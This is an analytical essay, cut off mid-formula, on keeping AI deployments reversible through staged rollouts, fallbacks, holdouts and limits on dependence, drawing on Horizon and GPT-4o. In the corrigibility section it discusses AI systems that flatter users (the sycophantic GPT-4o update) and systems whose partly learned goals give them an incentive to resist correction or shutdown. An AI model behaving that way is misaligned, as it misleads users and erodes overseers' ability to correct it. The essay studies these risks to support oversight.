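# Keeping AI deployment reversible: staged rollouts, sunset clauses, fallbacks, portability and limits on dependence

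## AI value errors that surface slowly, and what it means to undo a deployment

A deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) is reversible when the institution using it can return to an earlier version of the system, switch to another company's system, or do the work without AI. Institutions lose this ability easily because people, records and budgets adapt to whatever tool is in daily use. Five practices help preserve it. A staged rollout releases a system to a small group first, and to larger groups only after it passes a test. A sunset clause ends a permission or contract on a set date unless someone renews it. A fallback keeps people, procedures and equipment ready to do the work without the AI. Portability lets an institution move its data and instructions to another system. A dependence limit caps the share of work that goes to AI or to one supplier.

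Practices that keep a deployment reversible matter most when an AI's values are slightly wrong, the error takes years to notice, and the institution using it has meanwhile lost the ability to work without it. People don't need a sunset clause to remove a system that fails on its first day.

### What a value error is

A value error is a difference between what an AI system's behaviour promotes and what the people it serves would want on reflection. The definition concerns behaviour, so it applies whether or not the system has goals of its own. It includes "on reflection" because people often approve of a single output they would reject if they saw the combined effect of ten thousand like it.

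A hypothetical public benefits agency decides 200,000 claims a year. In year 0 it launches an AI system that reads each file, drafts the decision and recommends when to close the case. The system slightly favours closing cases quickly over the claimants' long-term interests. When a file is missing a payslip or hints at a disability that nobody has assessed, the system tends to recommend closing the case on the existing evidence, where a careful officer would have written to the claimant and waited. Each recommendation is defensible on its own. In year 2 the agency, pleased with its shorter queues, shuts down the old process. In year 6 a study matches old claims to debt and eviction records, and the agency's leaders recognise that thousands of people lost support they had qualified for.

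The detection lag is the time between when a harm starts and when people able to act on it recognise it. In this case it was six years, and for the last four there was no old process to go back to.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes a trial in which Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses an AI model to pick benefit claims for review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions. Careful staff may well catch a wrong decision on an individual claim, but they are less likely to notice a bias in which claims the model picks, because an officer who sees only the selected claims has nothing to compare them with.

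A value error, such as closing a case prematurely, is hard to notice because checking the case against its file turns up nothing wrong. By contrast, everyone notices an outage within minutes, and employees can spot a plain mistake, such as a misread income figure, by checking the output against the file. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) covers what may be plain mistakes. In it, a member of Congress says that some employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs report incorrect information from claims-processing tools.

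### How a small value error passes its tests

Suppose officers close 6 per cent of claims too early and the AI closes 7 per cent. Before launch, the agency compares 1,000 claims handled by the AI with 1,000 handled by officers. The expected gap is 10 claims, but chance alone would produce a typical gap of about 11, so the comparison could easily miss the difference. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the agency would need roughly 9,500 claims in each group. Across the whole caseload, one percentage point means 2,000 more people a year have their claims closed too early, or 12,000 by year 6.

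A bigger test would not be enough either, because the agency could tell which cases were closed too early only years later, if anyone collects that information at all. The agency does measure days to decision, and the AI looks better than the officers on that. It looks much the same on successful appeals, but people rarely appeal over an entitlement they have never heard of.

Real systems show the same problem of scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential. At that rate, a tester who read 500 conversations would more likely than not see no severe cases. The researchers mostly measured potential harm because they could rarely observe what users did next. Users gave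 a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general, so an approval score would have rated the riskier conversations more highly.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy. One suspected cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

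A familiar analogue is silent degradation, in which a service stays available while its decisions get worse. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a lender whose applicants gradually change until they no longer resemble the ones its credit-scoring model was built for. The model still scores every application on time, so availability monitoring shows no fault, but the scores become less accurate. Shelby recommends monitoring the model's inputs and the accuracy of its outputs, and setting in advance the level of error at which the service counts as having failed. That suits a system that starts out well and then drifts. The benefits agency's system was biased from launch, so comparing this month's decisions with those of year 0 would show no change. The agency would need an outside measure of how claimants fared, which takes a long time to obtain.

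### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described the general form of the agency's predicament in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) summarises the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, a technology's harms can be avoided only if someone knows that they exist or are coming and someone is able to change the technology. The two conditions rarely coincide. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough to justify it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge gave the example of the car, whose design and use were easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen how it would pollute the air.

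In year 1, the agency could have dropped its AI within weeks, but it had no reason to. By the time it had one, in year 6, its officers had left and its budget had shrunk to match the smaller staff.

Collingridge thought it hopeless to rely on better forecasting. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and where the harm it does is small and quick to undo. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money. The mistakes might be trivial, and how much to spend depends on how frequent and severe they will be, which Collingridge says nobody can forecast.

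This is a good objection to preserving correctability no matter what must be given up for it. The objection is weaker when people know something about the errors in advance, and Croy concludes that most technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and knowledge. AI value errors seem to fall there too. The agency could not have known in year 0 which way its system would lean, but after episodes like OpenAI's it had reason to expect that the system would lean some way. How much the agency should give up to keep its options open depends partly on the value of waiting for information.

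### Three grades of reversal

The price of undoing a deployment depends on how far back one has to go. A version rollback replaces a model with an earlier version of the same system. A supplier switch replaces one company's AI with another's. A return to work without AI goes furthest, and it needs a working fallback. Which of these cures a value error depends on where the error came from:

| Source of the agency's lean | Version rollback | Supplier switch | Return to work without AI |
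|---|---|---|---|
| The latest update | Cures it | Cures it | Cures it |
| The supplier's training choices, in every version | No | Cures it | Cures it |
| Something the suppliers' models share | No | No | Cures it |
| The agency's own targets or past decisions | No | No | Only if the agency changes those too |

OpenAI's flattering update belongs in the top row. The company finished releasing it on a Friday, decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. This is about as well as a reversal can go, because the flattery was strong enough to notice, the company caught it within days, and the previous version was still available. After six years, the benefits agency may find that the version from before the fault no longer runs, or that no such version ever existed.

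A rollback also leaves in place any flaws the earlier version already had, and flattery is common across the industry. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. On average, the models affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. When given posts from an internet forum whose members had voted the writer to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side about half the time. These are averages, so a customer who tested for flattery might find a supplier with less of it, but one who switched without testing would probably get another model that flatters.

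Suppliers share ordinary errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which is a greater concern for anyone planning to switch suppliers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting, with the errors of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models correlating at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. The suggested causes are overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human ratings and similar architecture, though leaked answers may account for some of the pattern.

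How suspicious this agreement is depends on how much agreement one would expect without a common cause. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that if some questions are simply hard, models will fail on the same ones even if they are independent. That is a fair caution about causes, but it does little to help the agency. If the new supplier's model closes the same ambiguous files too early, the effect on the claimant is the same whether the reason is common training data or the difficulty of the files. A better reason for doubt is that wrong quiz answers are only loosely comparable to value errors, and the models in these studies are now old. The flattery result is the closest evidence on value errors, and it is consistent with the quiz results.

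Shared errors also make it harder to catch mistakes by having one company's model check another's. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

Returning to work without AI removes the problems that the models share, but not those that come from the agency itself. If the system learned to close cases quickly from officers' past decisions, or from a target for clearing the queue, then officers working to that target will do the same to some extent. The agency may also have no working manual process to return to. Shelby calls a fallback fictional when the manual process has closed or withered, whatever the risk register records, and the agency is in that position from year 2. No grade of reversal repairs what has already happened, so someone still has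 to find the 12,000 claimants and reopen their cases.

### Why a willing AI is not enough

Collingridge used the word "corrigible" for decisions that are easy to correct, but AI safety researchers use it to describe AI systems. Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced this sense. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a broader sense, in which the system also helps to keep its developers or users informed and in control. Corrigibility is attractive partly because nobody has to specify the whole of human morality first, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025)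 explains. If the system accepts correction, its makers can get its values slightly wrong and fix them later.

Operators can correct value errors in a deployed system only if the institution around it can cope with the correction. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) states that a corrigible system will not work against its operators when safe shutdown procedures are "already designed and ready to execute". People have to design those procedures and keep them ready.

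Suppose the agency's system is perfectly corrigible, so it never resists correction or shutdown. In year 6 an official orders it to stop, and it stops. The next working day about 800 new claims arrive, with nobody to decide them. After a month about 16,000 households are waiting for money, and a minister has the system switched back on. This is lock-in, a state in which the expense and disruption of reversal are more than those in charge can or will accept, even when they know of the harm.

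Corrigibility in the broader sense might at least shorten the detection lag, since a system that reported figures on its own closures without being asked would give the agency data to examine. But the system would have to recognize that people would want to know about the pattern, and one that favours quick closures may class them as good service.

### Errors nobody recognises, and systems that resist

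Being able to reverse a deployment doesn't help with a value error that no one recognises, and some errors may make themselves harder to discover. Sharma and colleagues suggest that small distortions compound, because a person who acts on them ends up in circumstances that reflect them, possibly without realising it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the rulers of future societies could change course but never will, and the citizens endorse their situation because someone designed them to. That scenario assumes technology far beyond a claims system, but a mild version doesn't require it. By year 6, most of the agency's staff may have joined after the launch and learned to see closing a case in four days as good work. Whether something is a value error depends on what people would want on reflection, and by then the system has had six years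 to influence the standards they would use to decide.

The other limit is the assumption that the AI does not resist its own removal. A value error weakens that assumption. A system with slightly wrong values has only partly learned the intended goal, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) notes that many partly learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid further correction. The paper proposes a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible version, and shows it working in simple grid worlds and, through prompts, in language models. Assuming non-resistance is reasonable for software that drafts benefit decisions and can do little else, but less so for a capable agent with access to the agency's networks and influence over its staffing plans. With such an agent, a trained reserve of officers would still be worth having, but the agency would first have to get the system to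 stop.

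## How AI integration becomes hard to undo

Ordinary decisions about staff, software, records and contracts left the benefits agency unable to remove its AI, though nobody had decided to make it permanent. Most of these decisions looked like good management at the time, but each made a change that someone would later have to undo.

### Increasing returns and switching costs

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard account of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A technology has increasing returns when each adoption makes it more attractive to the next buyer, for example because more people now know how to use it. In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Suppose half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A buyer who prefers B by an amount g will still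 choose A once

r × (n_A − n_B) > g

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier buyers of each technology, and r is the value that each earlier buyer adds.

Suppose g is 10 points and r is half a point. Once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so the lead can only grow. Until then the lead goes up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game, and on average about 440 people buy before either technology gets that far ahead. The winner depends on which buyers happened to come early, and it may be the worse technology. After that, the subsidy needed to turn the market round grows with every sale. When A is 100 buyers ahead, a buyer who prefers B would need a subsidy worth 40 points to choose B.

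Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gave the famous example of lock-in. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. David held that August Dvorak's rival layout was faster, and cited US Navy trials in which retraining paid for itself within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor, and that Dvorak had probably helped to run the Navy's trials. Their reply damages the case that markets settle on inferior technology, but it matters less to an institution that already knows its system is harmful and wants to know how hard it will be to leave.

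Increasing returns look fairly weak for AI models themselves, because anyone can put the same question to three companies' models in a minute and gains little from other people using the same one. The returns build up in the software and expertise around the model. A supplier that already serves thirty benefits agencies will have software that connects to their payment systems and consultants who know the rules. The thirty-first agency will find it hard to justify choosing another supplier, even one whose model treats claimants better.

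Each customer also faces switching costs, which are the expenses it must repeat after a move, such as testing, retraining and rewriting instructions. These costs start near zero and grow with use. A customer can limit them only by doing some of the work before it needs to.

### Workflows, staff and records

Much of the difficulty of removing the agency's AI comes from the connections other systems have to it, rather than from the market for AI. In year 0 the system drafts decisions and an officer copies them across. By year 2 the payments software reads the drafts directly, the call centre's screens show the status that the AI assigns, and letters to claimants include its reasons. A programmer can add a connection like these in a week or two. To take the AI out, the agency has to find every one of them, and probably nobody kept a list, because each team built its own. To keep the AI removable,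 someone has to maintain that list, make the other programs read from a format the agency controls, and occasionally run them with the AI disconnected.

An agency can dismiss staff much faster than it can replace them. Suppose an officer decides 500 claims a year, so the agency needs 400 officers for its 200,000 claims. It can dismiss most of them within months. If it has let them all go and can later recruit and train 80 a year, getting back to 400 takes five years, assuming nobody quits and the agency can find trainers who still know the job. Any officers who stayed will also be out of practice. Closed offices are a smaller obstacle, since the agency can lease new ones sooner than it can rebuild an experienced staff.

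Records accumulate as cases are decided. An officer's file contains notes that another officer can read, but the AI's file may contain a score, a machine-written summary and links to documents that only the system can assemble. After six years, 1.2 million decisions exist in that form. The agency could pay to convert them, but a converted score is of little use to an officer who doesn't know what went into it. Rereading the original documents would be more reliable, if anyone kept them. Unreadable records also lengthen the detection lag, because claimants and their advisers can't see how the system reached a decision they suspect is wrong.

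### Laws, contracts and interests: the Horizon case

Laws and contracts can come to assume that a system will stay in place, and people can come to profit from keeping it. Both happened with Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system. Horizon shows in detail how an institution can keep a system that is harming people, although it is not AI and its faults were bugs rather than errors in its values.

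The Post Office began installing Horizon in about September 1999 and had it in every branch by early 2002, according to the Post Office Inquiry (2025). Before the rollout, some employees of Fujitsu, which supplied the system, knew it could show losses that did not exist. Postmasters, who run the branches, began to complain almost at once. The Post Office insisted that the data were accurate, held postmasters liable for the missing money and, from 2000 to 2013, prosecuted many of them. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people, and thousands more had to answer for illusory losses. In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls.

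Most of the twenty-year delay came after somebody knew the system could err and before the Post Office admitted it. The inquiry's chair concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version could err. Fujitsu replaced that version in 2010 with one that had similar faults. The version in use since 2017 was assumed to be more robust, but the chair wrote that this working assumption may no longer be wholly justified.

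The law made the errors harder to expose. Before 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that Parliament repealed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A postmaster accused of theft therefore had to find a fault in a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could inspect.

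The government asked for views on the presumption in January 2025. It still stood in March 2026, when members of the House of Lords complained about it in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the postmasters, suspected that ministers had set the question aside as too hard. The rule is difficult to change partly because a quarter of a century of practice is now based on it. The government's paper notes that prosecutors use computer evidence in many routine cases, such as driving offences, so a change could disrupt the courts. Only legislation or a new ruling can reverse this kind of dependence, and both take years.

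Contracts accumulate in a similar way. The Post Office's agreement with Fujitsu dates from July 1999. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) records that the extension to March 2026 dropped Fujitsu's duties to provide court, litigation and prosecution support. Until then, the contract had also required Fujitsu, which supplied the disputed data, to help defend them in court.

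In November 2025, the Post Office extended the contract again, to March 2027. Its notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), values the extra year at £41 million and warns that a further 6 to 12 months may be necessary. The contract was originally worth about £847 million and is now worth £2.479 billion, a total that takes account of price changes and inflation.

Both notices give the same reasons for staying with Fujitsu. Horizon is five systems in one, written in outdated programming languages and covering everything from banking to parcels. Changing contractors would cause problems with moving data and passing on know-how, and the Post Office would have to pay for two systems at once. It would "not be possible to simply hand this system over to another supplier".

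This description warrants some suspicion. The procurement rule that the Post Office was using lets a public body extend a contract in this way only if changing contractor is impractical, so the Post Office had a strong incentive to describe the change as it did. In 2026 it signed a contract with Accenture to take over running Horizon, which is more or less the handover that the notices had ruled out. The Post Office could not change supplier before a deadline a few months away, but it probably can with several years and several hundred million pounds.

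The Post Office had already lost years on an in-house replacement for Horizon. That project was badly delayed by October 2023, and the Post Office later abandoned it in favour of outside suppliers, at a planned cost of £492 million, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. The suppliers are now under contract, but the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* (2026) gives no date for the changeover, and the timetable is still in preparation. Branches therefore still use Horizon, and Fujitsu will support it until the parties agree a timetable for its exit. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reported in October that 87 per cent of compensation claims had been settled. Redress has passed £1.7 billion, about twice the original value of the Horizon contract.

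Fujitsu earned money from Horizon every year, so it had an obvious interest in keeping the system. The Post Office had a less obvious and perhaps stronger interest, because each prosecution that relied on Horizon's data made it more embarrassing to admit that the data could be wrong. According to Lord Beamish, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position. Interests like this grow with every decision that somebody would have to answer for, and the people who hold them usually have the authority to order a reversal. At the benefits agency, for example, the managers whom ministers praised for shorter queues in year 1 may be running the agency in year 6. In the Horizon case, outsiders broke the deadlock, including members of Parliament and about 555 claimants who went to court.

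### Users' attachment: the withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users can become attached much faster. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's main model for little more than a year when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew the older model. Users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities.

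Two studies have since analysed posts from the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found that 27 per cent expressed a personal attachment, such as a feeling of companionship. About 6 per cent combined attachment with practical dependence. Many users had built their work around the model, and paying customers in particular resented losing the right to choose their own tools. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and put 11 per cent under collective action and nearly 10 per cent under users' rights and the governance of AI. Some users had gone from missing a product to campaigning politically. Neither study shows how common the attachment was among customers generally, because people who post under a protest hashtag are hardly typical.

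OpenAI's figures suggest that few people still used GPT-4o by the end. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. That figure slightly understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty pays, 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o did so. Users protested again, and Fortune (2026) described thousands of messages about the model arriving during a live podcast with Altman. This time OpenAI went ahead with the removal, although developers could still use the model through its programming interface.

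The six-month overlap was probably decisive. OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. People seem to let go of a system they are attached to if they get notice, a period when they can use both the old and new systems, and a good enough replacement.

The episode is more troubling as a precedent for correcting value errors. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, but the model kept a reputation for pleasing people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If the fault in a system is that it tells people what they want to hear, some of them will fight to keep it. GPT-4o's users succeeded in keeping their model within days, while Horizon's users tried for years to get their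 system fixed or removed. The benefits agency could easily face pressure to keep its system, since most claimants like a decision in four days and cannot see what a slower one would have given them.

### Lock-in on the scale of a society

A competing supplier, a court or a new government can often force an institution out of lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill argues that AI could weaken such outside pressures for a whole society. MacAskill reasons that past upheaval had causes, and that some of these may end. Rulers die, cannot fix the values of the next generation, and cannot build institutions that reliably pursue their goals after them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, might remove each of those limits. MacAskill offers this argument in reply to people who think the effects of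 anything done today will fade over the centuries, as those of nearly everything in history have.

One of MacAskill's mechanisms is a constitution that AGI enforces. A government trains a system to understand and uphold the constitution, gives it control of law enforcement, and stores copies in several places. The government periodically reloads the original system to check that later ones have not drifted from it. Keeping saved copies also lets a benefits agency roll back a bad update, and would let a regime reverse any move away from its constitution in the same way.

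MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a group secures power for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology to hold power indefinitely.

The group is less likely to keep power than the doubling suggests. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting through seven steps, which cover 1,270 years, is only 48 per cent, and it falls towards zero with further steps. If the risk of failure halves at each step, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the chance of continuing for ever levels off at about 81 per cent. The argument therefore depends on the risk of losing power falling at every step, and quickly. MacAskill's reasons for expecting this, which include AI forecasting, the absence of rivals and populations designed to be content, are all conjectures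 about technology that does not exist yet. MacAskill does not claim certainty, and estimates that the range of possible values for the long-run future, measured by its variance, will narrow by about a third this century.

MacAskill's scenarios mostly involve somebody who wants to stay in charge, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could also lose control without anyone intending it and without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on. An organisation's decision to replace people with a cheaper and better AI may be sensible by itself. Together, such decisions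 remove the need for human participation, and with it much of the pressure that kept these systems responsive.

The process takes away the leverage people would use to reverse it. Officers at the benefits agency could once have refused to apply a rule that hurt claimants, and the agency would have had to listen because it couldn't decide claims without them. By year 2, hardly any officers are left to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses reinforce each other. A state that draws most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that no longer depend on human workers or customers can spend their wealth to shape the state's rules.

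Retired people are a difficult case for this argument. They do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are careful not to offend them, which suggests that votes and property give people political influence even if they don't work. Pensioners probably keep this influence because they live among workers whom the state does need, under institutions built when it needed nearly everyone. No society has tried doing without those workers too, so the example weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

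### Whether slow adoption leaves time to correct

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these fears assume too fast a change, and that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Inventing a method, building a product on it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate processes, and the last is the slowest, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, although it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They also note that factories gained little from merely swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after firms had redesigned their buildings and jobs around electricity.

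The history of the factories comes from the economist Paul David, who also wrote about the QWERTY keyboard, and the two stories fit together well. An institution becomes locked in by reorganising itself around a technology, and reorganisation is slow. If that is right, there should be a long period in which institutions use AI without having reorganised around it, and in which others can learn from early adopters' mistakes. The kind of lock-in that Kulveit and colleagues describe would then develop gradually enough for voters and regulators to anticipate it.

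Some of the evidence from 2026 supports this. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which does similar work to the invented agency, had not gone beyond its trial. The Post Office's record is less reassuring, because replacing its Horizon system has taken longer than installing it. Horizon reached every branch in a little over two years. More than three years after the delays to its replacement became clear, the Post Office still has no published date for switching Horizon off.

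The argument has another gap, because an organisation may take years to adopt AI but its supplier can then change the underlying model in a day. Six months after GPT-5 appeared, all but 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were choosing a model newer than GPT-4o or using the default. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company also retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release. Institutions that use the programming interface have more control, since OpenAI kept the retired models available there. The usage and retirement figures measure how fast versions replace each other, not how many institutions have reorganised around AI, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor care about most.

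Even if they are right about the pace, slow adoption helps only if it is slow compared with the time it takes to detect harm. Suppose that similar benefits agencies adopt the same system at a steady rate, and that the first one discovers the harm after six years. If the spread takes forty years, 15 per cent of the agencies will have adopted the system by then. If it takes ten years, 60 per cent will have, and if it takes five, all of them will have. The agencies that have not yet adopted it also benefit only if the first one publishes what it found, whereas the Post Office, in a comparable position, denied it in court.

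## Staged rollouts

A staged rollout gives an institution a chance to learn of a harm before everyone depends on the system, as slow adoption does for a society. It works well when a fault appears before the next expansion, but badly for errors in the system's values that take years to surface. A few simple calculations give an idea of how badly.

### The procedure

Engineers usually begin with silent running, or shadow mode, in which the new system handles real cases alongside the old process but nobody acts on the new system's output. At the benefits agency, the AI would draft a decision on each claim while an officer decided the claim as before.

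Silent running can detect a small difference with fewer claims than a comparison of two separate groups, because the AI and an officer both decide the same claim. Suppose that in every 1,000 claims the AI would close 25 that officers keep open, and would keep open 15 that officers close. The AI would then close ten more claims per 1,000 than officers do, the same one-point gap that would take two separate groups of about 9,500 claims to detect. With paired decisions the agency needs only about 3,100 claims, or four working days' worth. This would show only that the AI and the officers differ, not which of them is right, and managers worried about the queue might well conclude that the officers are too slow to close cases. Silent running also can't show what happens to claimants, or how officers will behave once they have a finished draft in front of them.

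Next, the agency lets the system handle a small share of real claims, perhaps 1 per cent. It should pick them at random, because volunteers, or a district with unusually simple cases, may do well with a system that would harm other people. Before this group starts, the agency writes down the gate: what it will measure, what result it needs, the minimum time it will wait and who decides. If it leaves this until afterwards, managers can choose whichever measures the system passed. When the system passes, the agency enlarges the group in steps, perhaps to 5, 20 and then 50 per cent of claims, with another gate before each step.

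Companies that run large websites constantly release changes in stages. *SQR* (2018) describes software that recommends when to enlarge an online experiment, balancing speed, the quality of the measurements and the risk to users. Its method guarantees an error rate only when the decision to enlarge depends on a single measure, and most institutions care about several. With 20 independent measures and the usual 5 per cent threshold, a harmless system has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one by bad luck. A team that gets used to false alarms may start approving releases without proper scrutiny.

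The rollout should stop short of 100 per cent of claims. Officers should go on deciding a random share, called a holdout, without the AI, for years if necessary. The agency also needs triggers for withdrawal, which are conditions that require it to shrink or stop the rollout without further debate. For example, it might have to do so if officers overturn more than 2 per cent of the AI's closures in any week. Somebody on duty must have the authority to act on a trigger. The agency also keeps the earlier version of the system, with its instructions and settings, and practises restoring it. A first AI system has no earlier version, so the agency would have to return to the old process.

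### What a clean stage proves

Many gates amount to seeing no serious harm in the first n cases. If the true rate of harm is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a Canadian statistician, Hanley, who published it in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*. Doctors use it to interpret small trials. In *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, Aronson gives the example of an adverse reaction that nobody sees among 100 patients. The reaction may still affect up to 3 per cent of people who take the drug. If nobody sees it among 1,000 patients, the limit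 falls to 0.3 per cent.

A hundred claims without a problem would therefore give the benefits agency weak evidence that the system is safe. A harm that affects 3 per cent of its claimants would reach 6,000 people a year.

### Harms that surface after the stage ends

The rule of three assumes that any harm is visible by the time somebody looks. Value errors violate that assumption. Suppose the time from a decision to visible harm follows an exponential distribution with mean m, so that a harm which has not yet surfaced is equally likely to do so on any given day. If everyone in the group starts together, a stage of length T reveals this share of the eventual harm:

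1 − exp(−T/m)

Take a stage of 30 days with 10,000 people, in which the system harms 1 per cent of them and the mean lag is three years. The system harms about 100 people, but the share revealed is 2.7 per cent, so on average only 2.7 of them show it before the gate. If the harm rate is 0.1 per cent, the system harms about ten people, and the chance that none of them shows it is about 76 per cent. Longer stages do better, though slowly:

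| Length of stage | Share of harm revealed | Visible cases, if the system harms 100 people | Chance of seeing none, if it harms 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.7% | 2.7 | 76% |
| 6 months | 15% | 15 | 22% |
| 1 year | 28% | 28 | 6% |
| 3 years | 63% | 63 | 0.2% |

The lag also weakens the rule of three. If only 2.7 per cent of harm has had time to surface, 10,000 clean cases provide about as much evidence as 270 would with no lag. They rule out only harm rates above about 1.1 per cent, whereas with no lag they would rule out rates above 0.03 per cent.

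The agency could make up for a short stage with a larger group, but this would harm more claimants. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, running the system on about 110,000 people for 30 days would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, and would harm about 110 people. Running it on 10,000 people for 13 months would give the same chance and harm about ten. For slow harms, at least, waiting with a small group reveals as much as wide use and harms far fewer people, although some people argue that wide use is the best way to discover harms.

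Even these figures are optimistic, because a case can be visible without anyone recognising it. If 5 per cent of claimants fall into serious arrears each year for other reasons, about 40 of the 10,000 will do so during the 30 days, and two or three more would not stand out.

Ordinary practice in the software industry is a poor guide to how long a staged rollout of AI should last. According to *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024), experimenters must choose what share of users to include, perhaps 1, 10 or 50 per cent, and how long to run the test, from a day to many weeks. Some keep users in the same group for weeks or months. That is long enough to learn whether people tire of a new feature, but too short to detect harms that develop slowly, such as an eviction that may come years after a benefit is wrongly refused.

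A small first group can give useful warning of a harm only if the harm appears before the rollout reaches most other people. If an agency expands an AI system from 1 per cent of claims to all of them in 90 days, but a harm takes three years on average to appear, nearly everyone will have had their claims handled by the same system by the time the harm is visible in the first group.

### Small harms and the held-back group

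Some harms are too small to notice in any one person. Suppose the AI leaves claimants £20 deeper in debt on average, and debts vary between claimants with a standard deviation of £2,000. No individual file would look wrong, but across 200,000 claims the loss is £4 million a year. The number of people needed in each of two groups to detect a difference is roughly

n ≈ 16σ²/Δ²

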